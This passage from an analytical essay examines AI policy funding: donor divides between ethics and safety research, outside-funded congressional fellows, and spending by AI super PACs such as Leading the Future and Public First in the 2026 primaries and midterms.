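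Leclerc argues that work spanning both camps fits neither set of donors. For example, a researcher might use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to find out how a language model encodes racial bias. Leclerc thinks this proposal would not match the language of the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, and none of Humanity AI's five areas mentions interpretability. But Leclerc infers this from the wording of the categories and doesn't name an applicant whom both donors turned away. A sympathetic reviewer could fund the project as interpretability research. Records of applications and decisions would be much better evidence.

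Leclerc also blames the funding divide for much of the research divide that Roytburg and Miller measured. Humanity AI can't have caused it, because the papers they studied date from 2020 to 2025 and the foundations announced the programme near the end of that period. The older donors could have contributed, but people who already disagreed may have applied to different funders.

Donors may still help keep the quarrel going. An ethics researcher who argues that extinction warnings distract from present harms also gives a progressive foundation a reason to fund more ethics work. A safety researcher who calls ethics work vague may appeal to a donor who values technical results. Leclerc suggests that the grant system rewards such arguments, but doesn't accuse either researcher of insincerity. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing researchers who criticise the other camp with similar researchers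 who don't.

### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows are temporary staff paid by an outside organisation. It is reasonable to ask who pays them, because they can write briefings, suggest questions for hearings and help to draft bills.

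Politico documented the payments and the placements. It also suggested that the fellows were part of a network steering Washington towards a focus on extinction risk and away from rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. It inferred this from the funder's known views and from critics' fears, and did not trace a change in a bill to a particular fellow. The programme's backers replied that it supplied technical knowledge the government lacked and did not promote particular policies. Both accounts may be partly right, because a programme can leave its fellows free to give whatever advice they like and still attract mostly people who share its donors' worries.

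That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some of the six worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who later helped Schumer write the Senate's AI roadmap. The roadmap emphasized research money rather than binding rules, which suited those companies. But nearly all of Schumer's guests could accept the spending, so the fellows may not have been the reason for that emphasis.

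If outside salaries are a problem, a rule against them should cover companies as well as effective altruists. Neither chamber appears to have changed its rules because of the articles, and Horizon went on placing fellows. But the reporting gave opponents of the safety camp something to cite, and Cruz relied on a later Politico article in the series when he complained about RAND's part in Biden's order.

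### Super PACs on both sides

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It supports light AI regulation and a federal law that overrides state ones. It has one arm for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission), one added later to support data centres, and a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

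Leading the Future claims more money than its filings show. NOTUS reported that the network claimed $125 million in total for 2025, while its main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, now shows that the network's super PACs have raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. The difference may be pledges or gifts to the network's non-profit, which outsiders can't check. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

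Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. It too has a super PAC for each party, and a non-profit, Public First Action. When its super PACs had spent only $3.48 million, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger". By late June, groups that Transformer classes as "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

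Some smaller groups do not fit neatly into either side. The Guardrails Alliance opposes the industry's money altogether, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future mostly helps Republicans. Meta has its own committees. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $65 million in two dormant ones and $1.9 million in spending by two others active in Texas and Illinois.

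*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

### Whose front?

Each network's critics describe it as a front for one company. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed trackers, told NPR that the rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Leclerc quotes a description of Public First's super PACs as "tied to Anthropic insiders and the effective altruism movement".

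Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) lists opposition to weak federal preemption among the group's priorities. Transformer learned by asking that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic (2026) stated in its July announcement that neither gift could go towards electing anyone to any office. These restrictions contradict many journalists' assumption that the first gift would pay for election advertisements, and Leclerc's claim that it proves money from effective altruists now pays for candidates.

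Public First Action can't spend Anthropic's $40 million on advertisements for candidates, but this condition restricts the group less than it seems to. A non-profit of this type must usually keep its election work below half of its total spending. If the group spends Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections without going over the limit.

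Anthropic has not been Public First Action's only large donor. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so its share was at most a quarter, and no more than 40 percent after its second gift. People at Anthropic have also given money that can go to campaigns. Dario Amodei gave the Public First super PAC $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, gave $100,000, according to filing data in the Campaign Finance Dashboard.

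The claim that Public First is a front for Anthropic is therefore exaggerated, but the public can't rule it out while the sources of most of the remaining $60 million are secret. Public First could settle much of the question by publishing its donors' names. It would also help to know whether the group has ever campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed.

Leading the Future's donors are public, and the claim that it is OpenAI's front is weaker. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, or 31 percent of the group's $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, or 62 percent together. Three households therefore supplied about 93 percent of the money. It would be more accurate to call the group Andreessen Horowitz's front, although the firm has also invested in OpenAI.

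OpenAI has also moved away from the network's programme, most clearly by backing California's chatbot law. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This makes it risky to infer OpenAI's position from the network's, or the reverse, but it doesn't prove that they are independent, because a company can disown a campaign that its president pays for.

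### What the advertisements talked about

Much of the advertising from the networks fighting over AI policy is about other issues. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Public First has been more direct, with one advertisement in New Jersey telling voters to ask Representative Josh Gottheimer to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

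Partisanship can override a group's position on AI. The Alliance for a Better Future wants tougher rules, but in the Kansas Senate race it ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement did not mention that the group also favoured regulation.

When an advertisement doesn't mention AI, the result of the race is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. For example, a voter who chose an Illinois Democrat because of a promise to oppose Trump did not endorse preemption by doing so.

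### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. It spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Several groups spent a total of $18 million to $19 million to support him, and estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries around the country, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

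On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

This race was a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. It was also a poor test of the money's effect, because Lasher was already the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether Bores would have won without the attacks on him, or finished further back without the spending in his defence.

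People in the industry disagree about whether Leading the Future gained anything. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, calling the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress answered that only losers need to spin. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher wants a moratorium on data centres and Bores doesn't. Ball's point is the hardest to dismiss, because the network removed an author of a law on AI catastrophes and got a representative who supported the same law and also wanted to restrict data-centre construction.

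Fundraising provides the clearest sign that the attack backfired. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited anger at the industry's spending. They have an obvious reason to say so, but the timing fits. Leicht had predicted in 2025 that heavy spending would attract opposing money and let candidates present themselves as the industry's targets. Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Leicht thought Fairshake had worked because few politicians or voters cared much about cryptocurrency, whereas more of them care about AI.

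### Win rates and the November results

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their primaries, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. The networks could both have such records despite their opposite aims if each mostly supported candidates who were already favourites.

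A super PAC can improve its record and earn some gratitude by spending a modest sum on a candidate who is almost certain to win. White (2026) calls this the "back the winners" strategy and shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how much more successful it can make a group look. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

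Leading the Future became more cautious after the New York primary. A few days before the November election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and concluded that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, although spending on safe seats is also an inexpensive way to win allies in office.

These were some of the larger November contests that involved AI money. Most of the results and sums come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

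| Race | Group | What it did | Result for the group's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1 | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8 | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
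| Alabama 2 | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |

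Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Republicans lost every race in the table except Nebraska. Groups that want stronger AI rules won three times and lost three times, depending mainly on which party they had helped.

Reports of the industry's defeat can therefore be misleading. On the morning after the election, White counted nine losses for the side with cryptocurrency or AI money behind it in the twelve competitive races called by then. Six of the nine involved AI money. Leading the Future paid for one of those six campaigns, in South Carolina. Public First or the Alliance for a Better Future, which both want more regulation, supported the other five. White notes in discussing Colorado that the industry is split, but a total for "AI money" still counts the defeats of people who want to regulate the industry as defeats for the industry.

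Local anger about data centres probably moved more votes than the super PACs did. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and in South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats. But Democrats gained seats across the country, and people who vote against a local data centre don't necessarily support testing frontier models. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

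### Whether the money frightened legislators

A super PAC can influence policy without changing an election if legislators are afraid of it. Kovacevich thinks the campaign against Bores was largely meant to warn other politicians what would happen if they pushed for regulation without the industry's consent. Public First's spending showed that politicians who did so would have help.

The threat lost credibility because Leading the Future did not mount a similar campaign against anyone else. Politico's anonymous source had predicted this in June, and filings show that nearly all of the $8.2 million the network spent opposing candidates was spent against Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the network. Encode is involved in the fight, but the federal proposals are consistent with his claim. By December, all three of the main ones would let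 states keep stronger laws, which is the opposite of what Leading the Future wants.

The network's spending in support of candidates has no clear effect either. It spent nearly $1 million supporting Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat. Morelle may be more open to the industry's views when a bill reaches him, and his votes from January will be better evidence of that than the filings.
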